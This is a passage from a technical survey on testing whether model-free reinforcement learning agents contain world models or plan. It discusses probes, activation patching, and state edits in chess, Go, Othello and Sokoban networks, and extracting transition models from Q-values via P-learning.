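Akam and colleagues show that a model-free learner can look like a planner if it has the right representation of its situation. They simulated a simplified version of the two-step task, a popular experiment. Action A leads to state *a* 80% of the time and to state *b* otherwise, and action B does the reverse. One state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities occasionally swap.

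Suppose a player chooses A, lands in *b* by chance and receives a reward. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat A, because a reward followed it. A planner becomes more likely to choose B, because B usually leads to *b*. Experimenters therefore check whether players switch actions after a rare transition leads to a reward.

One of the simulated agents, "reward-as-cue", passes this test without a transition model. It treats the previous outcome as a signal and learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward after each one. It chooses A after a reward in *a* and B after a reward in *b*, and does the opposite when there was no reward.

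This habit scores well. While *a* is the better state, the agent chooses A 80% of the time, whichever state it last reached. It therefore reaches *a* on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of trials and receives a reward on $0.68 \times 0.8 + 0.32 \times 0.2 = 61\%$, ignoring the trials just after a switch. In the simulations, a simple model-free learner received rewards on 59.4% of trials and the planner on 64.9%.

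A second agent keeps a running estimate of which state currently gives more reward, and has a fixed action for each case. Its score wasn't significantly different from the planner's, and its choices looked very similar. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting both models to the choices. The cue-based agent was easier to detect because only the most recent trial affected its choices.

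The best remedy is to change something the habit depends on. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task in which the transitions also reverse occasionally, so that A then leads mostly to *b*. A fixed rule such as "after a reward in *a*, choose A" stops working after a reversal, but a planner can update its model and keep planning.

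Suppose researchers train an agent's critic on thousands of versions of a game with different rewards, and the input identifies the version. The critic could learn a separate set of values for each version, so it could pass a test on a familiar version by retrieving those values. The test therefore needs changes, or combinations of changes, that never occurred in training.

### A transfer test for a frozen critic

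Revaluation tests require a learner that can still learn, but Naderi and colleagues froze their critic's weights. If they raised the reward for a diamond from 1 to 5, the critic would receive the same 1,345 numbers as before and give the same estimates. Those estimates would be wrong even if the critic contained a perfect transition function. The same would happen if iron pickaxes stopped working on diamonds but looked no different. Any fixed function gives the same output for the same input, so this failure isn't evidence about what the critic has learned.

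The altered Atari games don't have this problem when the change is visible, because a network can respond to what it sees, such as a motionless paddle. A network that receives its current goal as an input, or remembers recent rewards, can also respond to some changes in reward. For an ordinary frozen critic, researchers have to test whether a new learner can reuse what the critic represents.

*A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* uses a suitable formula. It writes the value as a weighted sum of features, $V(s) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}(s)$, takes the features from the successor representation, and learns only the weights. One could instead take the features from a hidden layer of a game critic. No one seems to have published such a test on a frozen critic, but it could work as follows in Crafter:

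1. **Choose a new reward and keep the old policy.** For example, pay 1 for every drink of water, although the original game rewards only the first. The recorded games already show when the agent drank, so researchers can calculate the new returns without playing again.
2. **Freeze the critic and train a new output layer.** The only things that can change are the weights $\mathbf{w}$.
3. **Train near the reward and test further away.** The training data could be short stretches of play that start up to five steps before a drink, plus stretches of the same length without one. The test states would come 20 steps before a drink. This copies the revaluation design, in which the learner experiences the change only in the later rooms.
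4. **Compare with other features.** The same procedure should be run on the raw observation and on an untrained network of the same shape. A visible lake is a good cue for drinking both 5 and 20 steps ahead, so even the raw observation will do fairly well.

If the critic's features did clearly better than both baselines, that would mean they contain predictions about future events that the original reward didn't cover. A successor representation would also beat both baselines, so the result wouldn't show that the agent had learned a transition model.

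To test for a transition model, researchers have to change a rule of the game and retrain the whole network a little. For example, they could change the game so that mining diamonds takes only a stone pickaxe, then briefly retrain the agent on states in which it holds a stone pickaxe and faces a diamond, with no iron in view. The policy has to learn the new rule too, because the agent's value estimates won't change if it never tries to mine the diamond.

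States that contain iron then provide the informative test. Under the old rule, iron was valuable partly because the agent needed an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. Under the new rule, the agent can mine the diamond without one, so nearby iron should add less value than before. A network that had only learned to associate stone pickaxes and diamonds with reward should not show this drop. Simulated returns from the retrained agent would show how large the drop should be.

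A negative result would be harder to interpret. The critic learned to output one number for one reward, so its last hidden layer may have discarded information that earlier layers still contain. Retraining can also damage a world model that the agent had already learned. Researchers could repeat the first test on each layer, and check after retraining that the critic's estimates are still accurate in states that the new rule doesn't affect.

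## Looking for a model inside the network

Most of the tests so far draw conclusions from a network's outputs, and a value network outputs only one number per state. To compute that number, it produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can record these activations, compare them with facts about the game, and change them to see how the output changes. This can distinguish two networks that give identical values for different reasons. The main risk is misinterpreting the activations, because they carry a great deal of information about the input whether or not the network uses it.

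### The steps of an internal test

Researchers start by choosing a fact that they can label automatically in thousands of states. No simple function should be able to compute it from the input (the criterion "learned"), and the output should depend on it ("causal"). A bad choice can spoil the rest of the test. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave several AI research systems a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether the agent forms plans, a question Bush and colleagues had studied. The best system recovered 75.8% of the original findings on average, and the others recovered between 6% and 19%. These weaker systems often started by choosing unsuitable facts to probe for, and then found almost nothing about how the agent forms or uses plans.

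The next step is to run the agent through many games and record the activations along with the correct labels. A linear probe computes a score for each possible label $k$,

$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g + b_k$$

where $g$ is the list of activations, and predicts the label with the highest score. Training changes only the probe's weights, while the network stays frozen. The test games should be different from the training games, because two consecutive positions from one game are nearly identical.

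Researchers then train the same kind of probe on a simple description of the input. If this baseline does equally well, the probe gains nothing from using the network's activations.

An intervention tests whether the output depends on the activations. Researchers can set them to zero (*ablation*), push them in a chosen direction (*steering*), or replace them with activations from another input (*activation patching*). *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) gives a clear example of patching in the Go program Leela Zero. In a ladder, the attacker chases the defender's stones across the board, and every attacking move forces a reply. The attacker captures the stones at the edge unless another of the defender's stones, a "ladder breaker", stands in the way. Across 50 pairs of boards, Leela Zero gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker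 and 3.4% with one.

To find out which activations produce this difference, one runs the network on the board without a breaker but inserts some activations from the board with one. The effect of the patch is

$$\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

A patch that does nothing scores 0%, and one that accounts for the whole difference scores 100%. Because the scale is logarithmic, a patch that lowered the probability from 39.7% to 11.6% would score 50%. In Leela Zero, a single channel near the start of the network had a very large effect. This shows that the move depends on that channel, but not that the network plays out the ladder, because a channel that only detected a defending stone on the right diagonal would have the same effect.

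Finally, researchers check whether the output changed as they predicted, and by more than it does after an arbitrary change of the same size.

### How high a probe score has to be

*How High Is 0.6?* calls the baseline's score the *floor* and the best score that the full input allows the *ceiling*. It then measures how much of the gap a probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

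For Othello-GPT the ceiling is 1, because the list of moves determines the board. The linear probe for black-and-white labels did no better than disc placement alone, scoring 0.745 against a floor of 0.762. The probe for mine-and-theirs labels scored 0.986 against a floor of 0.803, which covers 93% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

The two sets of labels describe the same board, but a linear probe can recover only one of them. A disc is black if it is mine and I am playing Black, or if it is theirs and they are playing Black. No weighted sum can compute this either-or combination, so a network that represents "mine" and "theirs" will fail a linear test for "black" and "white". A nonlinear probe scored 0.89 on the black-and-white labels, well above 0.80, the higher floor set by more flexible baselines. The poor linear score therefore reflects the choice of labels rather than a failure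 to represent the board.

The floor also depends on what the baseline receives. The table uses the best baseline of each kind and shows how much of the gap the same two linear probes recover:

| What the baseline receives | Floor | Black or white | Mine or theirs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The square and the move number | 0.62 | 33% | 96% |
| Also, whether the last few moves were on or near the square | 0.66 | 24% | 96% |
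| Also, who placed a disc there and how long ago | 0.80–0.81 | −30% | 92% |

The black-and-white probe seems to have found a third of what the network could have added when compared with the weakest baseline, but nothing when compared with the best one. The "mine or theirs" result hardly changes between baselines, so it is much more convincing.

The ceiling matters more when a probe predicts the future, because chance limits how accurate any prediction can be. Suppose a probe on a Crafter critic predicts whether the agent will drink within 20 steps, with a score of 0.88. If a predictor using only thirst and visible lakes scores 0.80, and the best possible predictor using the full observation scores 0.90, the probe has closed 80% of the gap between them. If we assumed a ceiling of 1 instead, the probe would appear to have closed only 40% of the gap.

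### Early probes in chess and Hex

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* was among the first studies to probe a game program for human concepts. Its method, as Litman (2026) describes it in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, was to train simple probes on different layers and at different stages of training. The probes recovered one such concept, the "bishop pair" (having both bishops), most clearly in the middle to late layers, very late in training.

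This showed that a program trained without human games can represent concepts that people use. But it is weak evidence of a world model, because whether a player has the bishop pair is a fact about the present position that a simple probe could detect directly from the input.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) applied similar methods to an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The board was 9 by 9 cells, and the concepts were ones that new players learn, such as the bridge, a pair of stones that the opponent can't separate with one move. Experts had already observed that AlphaZero used such concepts without mastering them.

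In Hex, a probe result and a program's moves can seem to disagree. Some cells are irrelevant because no stone there can change who wins. A probe might find that the network represents which cells these are, even though the program still plays in them. A program rewarded only for winning loses nothing by wasting a move in a position it will win anyway, so the wasted move has to lose a winnable game before it suggests that the policy ignores the information.

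### A value estimate in Pong

Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for value inside PPO agents that played Pong against each other. They noticed that the critic's estimate stayed mostly even until the ball had passed the agent, and suspected that the critic estimated value poorly.

An even estimate can be correct while both players can still return the ball, since two equally good players are equally likely to win the point. The estimate should change once a miss is certain. Suppose the ball will arrive in 10 steps, and the paddle is 30 pixels away and moves 2 pixels per step. The paddle can cover only 20 pixels in that time, so the agent has already lost the point, and a critic that tracks the game should lower its estimate at once. If the estimate falls only when the ball goes past, it is 10 steps late. Dumas and colleagues did not compare the estimates with actual returns, so it is unclear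 how often this happened. It would help to edit the state, as a reader of their report suggested, so that the paddle misses the ball by larger and larger amounts.

They also tried to find value in the activations without using labels. One player's gain in Pong is the other's loss, so the value $f(s)$ for one player should be minus the value $f(s')$ for the other at the same moment. They trained a probe to minimise

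$$\big(f(s) + f(s')\big)^2 + \alpha\Big[\big(1 - |f(s)|\big)^2 + \big(1 - |f(s')|\big)^2\Big]$$

The part in square brackets stops the probe from outputting zero everywhere. In some layers, the probe found which side the ball was on, or which side it was approaching, instead of value.

The formula explains this failure. A probe has zero loss if it outputs +1 for one player and −1 for the other according to the ball's side, but a loss of $2\alpha$ if it correctly outputs 0 for both players in an even rally. Training therefore favored probes that tracked the ball's side over probes that gave accurate values. The method did find value-like directions in the critic's late layers with some versions of the loss. In the policy network, only a probe trained on the critic's outputs found them.

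### Look-ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known internal evidence of look-ahead, found in Leela Chess Zero with its search turned off. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads copy information between these lists.

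Jenner and colleagues started with puzzles from the chess site Lichess that have a single winning line. The player makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second. They kept about 22,000 puzzles that Leela solved but weaker networks found difficult. This selection makes it more likely that the solutions depend on looking ahead, but it also means the results describe difficult puzzles that Leela gets right, not ordinary positions.

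Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, summarise the three tests and repeat them:

1. **Patching.** The researchers made a small change to the board that affected Leela's output strongly and a weaker network's output only slightly. They then copied the activations of one square from the changed board into the original. In the middle and late layers, the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct first move.
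2. **Ablation.** One attention head, number 12 in layer 12, copies information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. A head has $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ connections between squares, and the researchers set just this one to zero. The probability of the correct move often fell sharply.
3. **Probing.** From the activations on the first move's landing square, a probe predicted where the third move would land, and then which square the piece would come from. In Sandmann and colleagues' replication, its accuracy reached up to 90% on solved puzzles. A network with random weights served as a control.

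A square could matter for reasons other than a future move there, such as being beside an exposed king. The ablation is harder to explain this way, because it concerns information passing between two particular squares of the winning line. But the network might have learned that a certain sacrifice usually goes with a certain follow-up, without working out why the follow-up is possible.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* extends the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. It groups the puzzles by where the moves land. In the pattern 112, the opponent recaptures on the square the player just moved to, and the player then moves elsewhere. In 123, all three moves land on different squares.

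The results depend heavily on the pattern. The head in layer 12 was most important in 112, where patching it lowered the log odds of the correct move by 0.73, enough to reduce a 50% chance to about 33%. In 123, no single head had a strong effect. For five-move puzzles, the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect in the pattern 11223 and hardly any in 11233. Probes recovered the seventh move better than chance, but with low accuracy.

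A general simulator should work for any legal sequence, so this unevenness suggests more specialised routines. The opponent's replies also had no significant direct effect when they landed on a square of their own, although probes could recover them. A simulation would need those replies because the player's next move depends on them. However, patching one square at a time can miss information that the network spreads over many squares.

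The best evidence that Leela compares alternatives comes from 609 puzzles with two good lines, where it gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. One would expect this if the network chose between first moves partly by what they lead to. Even so, according to the study, its results don't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

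### Correct moves that later layers override

A network that looks ahead may not play the move it finds. Sandmann and colleagues passed the activations of each layer through the final output stage to see which move the network would play if it stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using the same selection criteria that had yielded 23,601 solved ones. Just under half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

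The look-ahead mechanism seemed to work normally in these puzzles. In 61.6% of the puzzles, setting the one connection in layer 12 to zero had a larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero. The probe's accuracy for the third move was up to 79%.

The cause seems to be a preference for cautious play. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues steered layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 it had solved before. Random changes of the same size helped far less.

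The training objective does not explain the wrong moves. Leela's policy head learns to match the moves its search prefers, and in the forgotten puzzles the search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. Caution works in most games, but the network also plays cautiously in rare positions where caution fails. A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the relevant knowledge.

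### Tracing a single move

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) followed the computation through all the layers of another Leela network. They approximated each layer with a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these respond to something recognisable, such as squares that an enemy rook defends. They then switched features off one at a time and measured how the move probabilities and the features in later layers changed.

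The main example is a position where White can checkmate in one move by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. A bishop protects the queen there, and Black's rook doesn't defend the square. The network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture.

| Change | Probability of the mating move |
| --- | --- |
| None | 28.8% |
| Block the information that the bishop controls h7 | 23.4% |
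| Reverse the features that carry this information | 0.7% |
| Copy the signal "enemy rook defends this square" to h7 | 9.3% |
| Switch off the feature that detects White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |

The rook result confirmed a specific prediction. If the rook defended h7, Black could capture the queen and avoid mate, so the network's preference should change, and it did. This is good evidence that the network's choice of move depends on attack and defence in the way the rules require.

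However, the pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the mate, yet its presence cut the probability from 91.7% to 28.8%. This suggests that the network does not reliably work out the result of the queen's move, since it would then find the mate with or without the pawn. Lin and colleagues trace the effect to features that overvalue defence, which fits the cautious play that Sandmann and colleagues found.

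Lin and colleagues also compared the features behind the network's top two moves in many positions. On average, the two sets shared 7% of their features, compared with 0.2% for random sets. They describe this as parallel reasoning about different moves. But two moves usually involve different squares, so one would expect mostly separate features even without look-ahead.

A computation can also move to a different layer while the weights stay the same. Litman studied Maia-3, an eight-layer chess network that imitates human players and takes a skill rating as an input. The attention heads that mattered for knight forks were on average 0.88 layers deeper at a rating of 2500 than at 700. A test that examines one layer at one setting could therefore miss a computation that happens in a different layer at another setting.

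### Evidence about moves and evidence about values

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the move output. In the patching, ablation and steering experiments on Leela, researchers measured how the probability of a move changed. None of these results shows that the value estimate uses the same information.

Leela's policy and value heads share all 15 layers, so information about future moves is available to both. It is less clear whether the value head uses it. Probe accuracy for future moves drops sharply in the last layer, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* suggests that both heads rely more on the next move than on later ones.

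Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the player's chances higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. In those puzzles, the network's value estimates were right where its policy was wrong. But the researchers made each move on the board before getting the value estimate, so the value head had one fewer move to look ahead. In a mate-in-one puzzle, it only had to recognise that the game was over.

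A direct test would be to repeat the patching experiment but record the value estimate instead of the move. In a puzzle that the player can win only through the combination, disturbing the third move's landing square should lower the estimated chance of winning. If the player has a second, unrelated way to win, the same disturbance should make little difference. A general loss of accuracy would affect the estimates for both positions similarly.

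### Reading a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban offers stronger evidence, because researchers have decoded an agent's plan for the whole board. The agent pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. The researchers studied a network from *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). The network has no component that predicts the next state. Its three layers have a memory, and it runs all three layers three times before each move. Each run is called a *tick*.

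This agent behaved as if it planned, solving considerably more puzzles when it had extra thinking time at the start. But more computation could help without any planning, so Bush and colleagues examined its network. They require that a planning agent forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence its actions.

Bush and colleagues chose two facts about each square: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Each fact has five possible labels (up, down, left, right and never), and the correct one is known only after the game. The smallest probe received the 32 activations at one square, so it had $32 \times 5 = 160$ weights. They trained it on 3,000 games and tested it on 1,000 new ones. Most squares have the label "never", so they averaged the scores for the five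 labels to keep a probe from doing well by always predicting it.

The probes did far better than probes of the same size trained on the raw observation. That baseline is easy to beat, because one square of the observation contains nothing about the rest of the board, while the network's activations at that square include information from other squares. A stronger baseline would be a simple rule, such as sending every box to the nearest target by the shortest route. The probes would then have to do better than the rule in levels where the obvious route is blocked.

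Such levels provide the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. Bush and colleagues decoded the plan during the computation and drew it as arrows on the board. In one level, the arrows first followed an appealing but impossible route to a target, then switched to a longer one that worked. In others, the arrows grew forward from a box, backward from a target, or in several places at once. These are selected examples, so they show that the agent can revise a plan but not how often it does.

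The researchers then showed that the plan affects behaviour. By changing the activations that represent it, they could make the agent form and carry out a different plan. The plans also appeared at the same stage of training when the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the plan decoded from the network predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. The plan gets longer and more accurate over the first few steps of a level. At the start, the agent sometimes walks in circles, which gives it more time to compute, and training rewards this habit.

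### How the network builds the plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) worked out much of the mechanism without probes. The network's memory has 96 channels, each with one number per square. In 59 of them, called "path channels", a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a certain direction. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover later ones. This lets the network store two plans for the same square, for instance when one box has to cross it now and another later.

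The network builds a path in small steps. Suppose a box stands in column 2 of a row and its target is in column 6, so the agent has to push it right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. In an idealised version, the network first marks column 2 because the box is there, and column 5 because it is next to the target. A set of weights called a *plan extension kernel* then copies the mark in column 2 forward to column 3 and the mark in column 5 backward to column 4, which completes the path.

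If a wall blocks the path, the network puts a negative number there. The same kernels carry the negative number back along the path and erase the path's last few steps, so another route can replace it. Where two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The kernel for "right" moves a mark one column to the right, just as pushing a box to the right moves the box. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe the kernels as part of a learned transition model. This is the closest finding in this section to a world model in the strict sense, because the weights represent the effect of an action and not just which action comes next.

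To confirm which channels store the plan, the researchers erased the channels' memory of earlier steps. The share of solved levels fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37 channels. It fell by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

They also tried to make the agent take a different action by changing the activations:

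| What the researchers changed | Successful interventions |
| --- | --- |
| Channels for the next action | 98.9–99.7% |
| Channels for the paths of boxes | 86.3% |
| Channels for the agent's path | 53.2% |
| Directions found by a probe for boxes | 82.5% |
| Directions found by a probe for the agent | 20.7% |

The near-perfect score in the top row is weak evidence of planning, because those channels feed almost directly into the output. The 86.3% for box paths is stronger evidence, because the network has to turn a path into an action. The score for the agent's path is lower partly because that path matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

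In the most impressive test, the researchers strengthened the plan extension kernels by a factor of 1.4. This stabilised longer paths, and the agent, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, then solved a 40 by 40 level. The researchers also found similar channels and kernels in four other networks that they trained separately.

The network computes its action and its value estimate from the same final activations, but these experiments measured only actions and solved levels. Nobody seems to have tested whether erasing the path for one box lowers the value estimate by roughly the reward for placing that box.

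Sokoban also suits this kind of analysis unusually well because its levels have definite solutions and the network's activations form a grid that matches the board. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) explores implicit planning by model-free agents in open-ended environments. Researchers working in such environments usually have no known solution to compare with a decoded plan, so they depend more on close study of what the agent does.

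### Future moves without general rules

A network can represent its future moves without representing the rules of the game. Bush and colleagues' probes use labels that describe what the agent will do, so the labels depend on its policy. A transition function also has to cover actions the agent would never choose.

A chess network might see thousands of positions where a queen sacrifice forces a rook to capture and a knight then gives mate. It could store the knight's move together with the pattern. A probe would find the move, and patching would show that the network's choice of the queen sacrifice depends on it. To test whether the network follows the rules, researchers could edit the position so that the rook can't legally capture but the rest of the pattern remains. A stored association should still produce the knight's move, but a computation based on the rules should produce a different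 continuation.

The kernels in Sokoban are less open to this objection, since they apply the effect of a push at every square. But some of that generality comes from the network's design, because a convolutional layer uses the same weights everywhere on the board, so a rule learned in one place automatically holds everywhere else. The kernels also cover only part of the game, mainly how pushes move boxes and where obstacles stop them.

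Probing a network for the current state doesn't show whether it has learned the transitions between states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrate this with a simulated pole on a cart. They gave a planner a perfect representation of the state and added noise to its predictions of the next state. Probes for the state scored perfectly at every noise level, while the planner's reward fell.

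Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider propose testing the transitions directly. If $z_t$ is the network's internal state and $\hat{f}$ its learned dynamics, the prediction $\hat{f}(z_t, a_t)$ should match the internal state that the network computes from the real next observation. Several agents with built-in dynamics models failed this test and still earned high rewards. One of them, TD-MPC2, also has networks for reward, value and policy. When they removed those three networks and planned with the dynamics alone, the agent did as well as before on tasks where its dynamics were accurate. On two tasks with image input, where the dynamics were poor, its reward dropped sharply because the other networks had been making up for the bad model.

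An ordinary critic has no built-in $\hat{f}$ to test, so researchers would first have to find one in its weights. The Sokoban network has a candidate. Researchers could apply its kernel for "push right" to the activations that mark a box's position, have the agent make the push, and compare the kernel's output with the activations the network computes afterward. The comparison should include pushes the agent would never choose, such as one that traps a box in a corner.

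## Recovering the game's rules from an agent's values or choices

Researchers can sometimes calculate a transition function from an agent's outputs, without searching the network's weights for one, and compare it with the game's real transition function. This is the most demanding test of whether an agent has learned the rules, because the extracted function predicts the result of every action in every state, while a state edit checks one rule and a probe checks one fact.

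### Why one goal is rarely enough

The simplest method, Adamczyk's, applies to games without chance and identifies the next state by its value. In a small game with nearly exact values, it found the correct next state for every state and action. Adamczyk then made the values less accurate. As the theory predicted, the method tolerated larger errors when the states' values were further apart.

In games with continuous states, the method can only narrow the next state down to a range. Suppose the value changes by at least $L$ per unit of distance between any two states, and the Q-values are off by at most $\varepsilon$. The predicted next state is then off by less than

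$$\frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma L}\,\varepsilon$$

which is about 0.1 when $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. However, Letcher and colleagues point out that value functions rarely meet this condition in practice. In two or more dimensions, no smooth value function can meet it, because its values form a landscape with contour lines, and all the states on a contour have the same value.

Values for a second goal can narrow down the next state, because it must have the right value for both goals. Adamczyk suggested combining value functions in this way. In the earlier maze, a northern and a southern square were both worth 0.66. Suppose the agent has also learned to reach another exit, two steps from the northern square and six from the southern one. For that goal, the squares are worth 0.81 and 0.53, which is enough to tell which of them "up" leads to.

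### P-learning

Letcher and colleagues extend this idea to games of chance. Their method, P-learning, applies to agents that learn Q-values for several goals. For each goal $g$ and each possible next state $s'$, let

$$M(s',g) = r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g)$$

This is what the next state is worth: the reward for arriving there plus the discounted value of continuing. The Bellman equation then becomes

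$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,M(s',g)$$

An experimenter who knows the rewards, the discount factor and the agent's policy can calculate every $M$ from the Q-values, because $V(s',g)$ is the average of the Q-values in $s'$ under the policy. Only the transition probabilities are unknown. For a given state and action, each goal gives one linear equation in these probabilities, and together the equations form the system $MP = Q$.

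In an earlier example, an action could lead to three states worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and its Q-value of 0.5 fitted many different rules. Suppose the agent has a second goal, for which the same states are worth 0, 1 and 0, and its Q-value for that goal is 0.6. Since probabilities sum to one, there are now three equations for three unknowns:

$$p_1 + 0.5\,p_2 = 0.5 \qquad p_2 = 0.6 \qquad p_1 + p_2 + p_3 = 1$$

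The only solution is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

P-learning reaches the solution by gradual correction. It starts with a guess for the probabilities and repeatedly applies the update

$$P \leftarrow P - \alpha M^\top (MP - Q)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The term in brackets is the difference between the Q-values that the current guess implies and the ones the agent actually has. Q-learning adjusts the values until they fit the game, while P-learning keeps the values fixed and adjusts the rules until they fit the values.

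Suppose the guess starts at one third for each state. This gives the correct Q-value of 0.5 for the first goal, but 0.33 instead of 0.6 for the second. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first update raises the middle probability from 0.33 to 0.47. Further updates bring the first two probabilities to 0.2 and 0.6. The third stays at 0.33 because that state is worth nothing for either goal, so the three add up to 1.13. Letcher and colleagues describe a version that prevents this by moving the guess to the nearest valid set of probabilities after each update. For larger games, they replace the table of probabilities with a neural network whose output layer can enforce the same constraint.

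With the first goal alone, the starting guess already implies the correct Q-value of 0.5, so P-learning would return that guess unchanged. The output would look like a finding about the agent. Letcher and colleagues prove that the result depends on the starting guess wherever the values leave the rules undetermined.

### How many goals are needed

The number of goals depends on how much chance the game involves. The table gives numbers that are sufficient for finite games with exact Q-values.

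| Game | Sufficient number of goals |
| --- | --- |
| No chance | 1 |
| At most $N$ possible next states per action, and the experimenter knows which | $N - 1$ |
| At most $N$ possible next states per action, but the experimenter doesn't know which | $2N - 1$ |
| Any state can follow any other | As many as there are states |

The example above belongs in the second row, with three known next states and two goals.

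These numbers hold for almost every choice of rewards. A maze with one rewarded exit is an exception to the first row, but adding a little random noise to the rewards removes the exception. Exceptions to the last row are rarer. Letcher and colleagues construct a game with three states and three goals in which the equations fail to determine the rules, but only when the discount factor is exactly $1/\sqrt{2}$.

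In continuous games, the proofs mostly require goals spread over a region of the state space, and sometimes over all of it. If a continuous game also involves chance, the proofs apply only to agents that follow the same policy regardless of the goal.

Real Q-values contain errors, which can cause larger errors in the recovered probabilities when two goals are too similar. Suppose the second goal in the example valued the three states at 1, 0.6 and 0. The correct Q-value would be 0.56, and subtracting one equation from the other would give $0.1\,p_2 = 0.06$. If the agent's Q-value were 0.54 instead, an error of 0.02, $p_2$ would come out as 0.4 rather than 0.6, an error of 0.2. With the original second goal, the same Q-value error would change $p_2$ by only 0.02.

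### Results in three games

Letcher and colleagues first tested P-learning in FourRooms, a small grid world. In the version without randomness, one goal was enough to recover the rules almost perfectly. A version with wind that sometimes pushes the agent off course required four goals, and a version with random teleporting required 20.

Their main test used Reacher, the simulated two-jointed arm. The four goals were fingertip positions one unit from the centre in each direction. The agent earned a reward for coming within 0.2 of the current goal, which also ended the attempt. After the agent's training, P-learning took less than ten seconds on one GPU and used no further experience of the game.

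The extracted model was far more accurate than the Q-values it came from. Its normalised mean squared error was 0.00012, compared with 0.57 for the Q-values. Always guessing the average usually scores 1 on this scale.

This can happen because P-learning needs the agent's values to be consistent with one another, but not correct. If every Q-value were too high by 0.5, the error would appear on both sides of the Bellman equation and mostly cancel. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the two sides would differ by only $0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$. The actual errors in Reacher were surely more complicated, but errors that change little from one state to the next would cancel in the same way.

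Letcher and colleagues then used the extracted model to plan for three goals the agent had never trained on:

- moving the fingertip to a point twice as far from the centre as any training goal
- bending the joints to particular angles
- making both joints turn at a particular speed

The resulting policies were close to optimal for all three, even though every training goal was a position. P-learning had sampled only speeds between −1 and 1, and the target speed was 2, so the model also had to extrapolate.

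To test whether better agents have better models, the researchers trained ten agents at each of 42 network sizes. The rank correlation between an agent's return and its model's error was −0.98. Success on the training goals had a correlation of 0.95 with success at planning for unseen goals. These results fit the theory, since a network that learns its values better gives P-learning better equations. The correlations don't show that the agents did well because they used a model.

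In MountainCar, a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. The model recovered from an agent trained on four target positions had an error of 0.0067. This was much larger than the error in Reacher, but the model was still good enough to plan for unseen goals, such as reaching the top without exceeding a certain speed. The model recovered from a second agent, trained on four target speeds instead, was almost the same.

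### Whether the accuracy comes from the agent

The two MountainCar models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real game, so they shared most of their mistakes. Letcher and colleagues conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But the extraction procedure was the same for both models and could have introduced the same mistakes into each. The two agents also had the same network design and started from the same part of the valley, which could have left similar gaps in what they learned.

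The procedure also had a built-in advantage in both continuous games, where the model predicts the next state as the current state plus a learned change. Physical systems change little in one short step, so such a model can score well by predicting almost no change. If a joint's angle can be anywhere on the circle, an error of 0.00012 corresponds to a typical mistake of about 0.02 radians, or one degree. How good that is depends on how far the joint moves in a step.

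The planning results are therefore better evidence than the error scores. A planner could not use a model where nothing changes to reach a target speed, because all actions would look equally good. The results across the 42 network sizes are also evidence, because the extraction procedure was the same for all of them but the model's error depended on how well the agent had learned.

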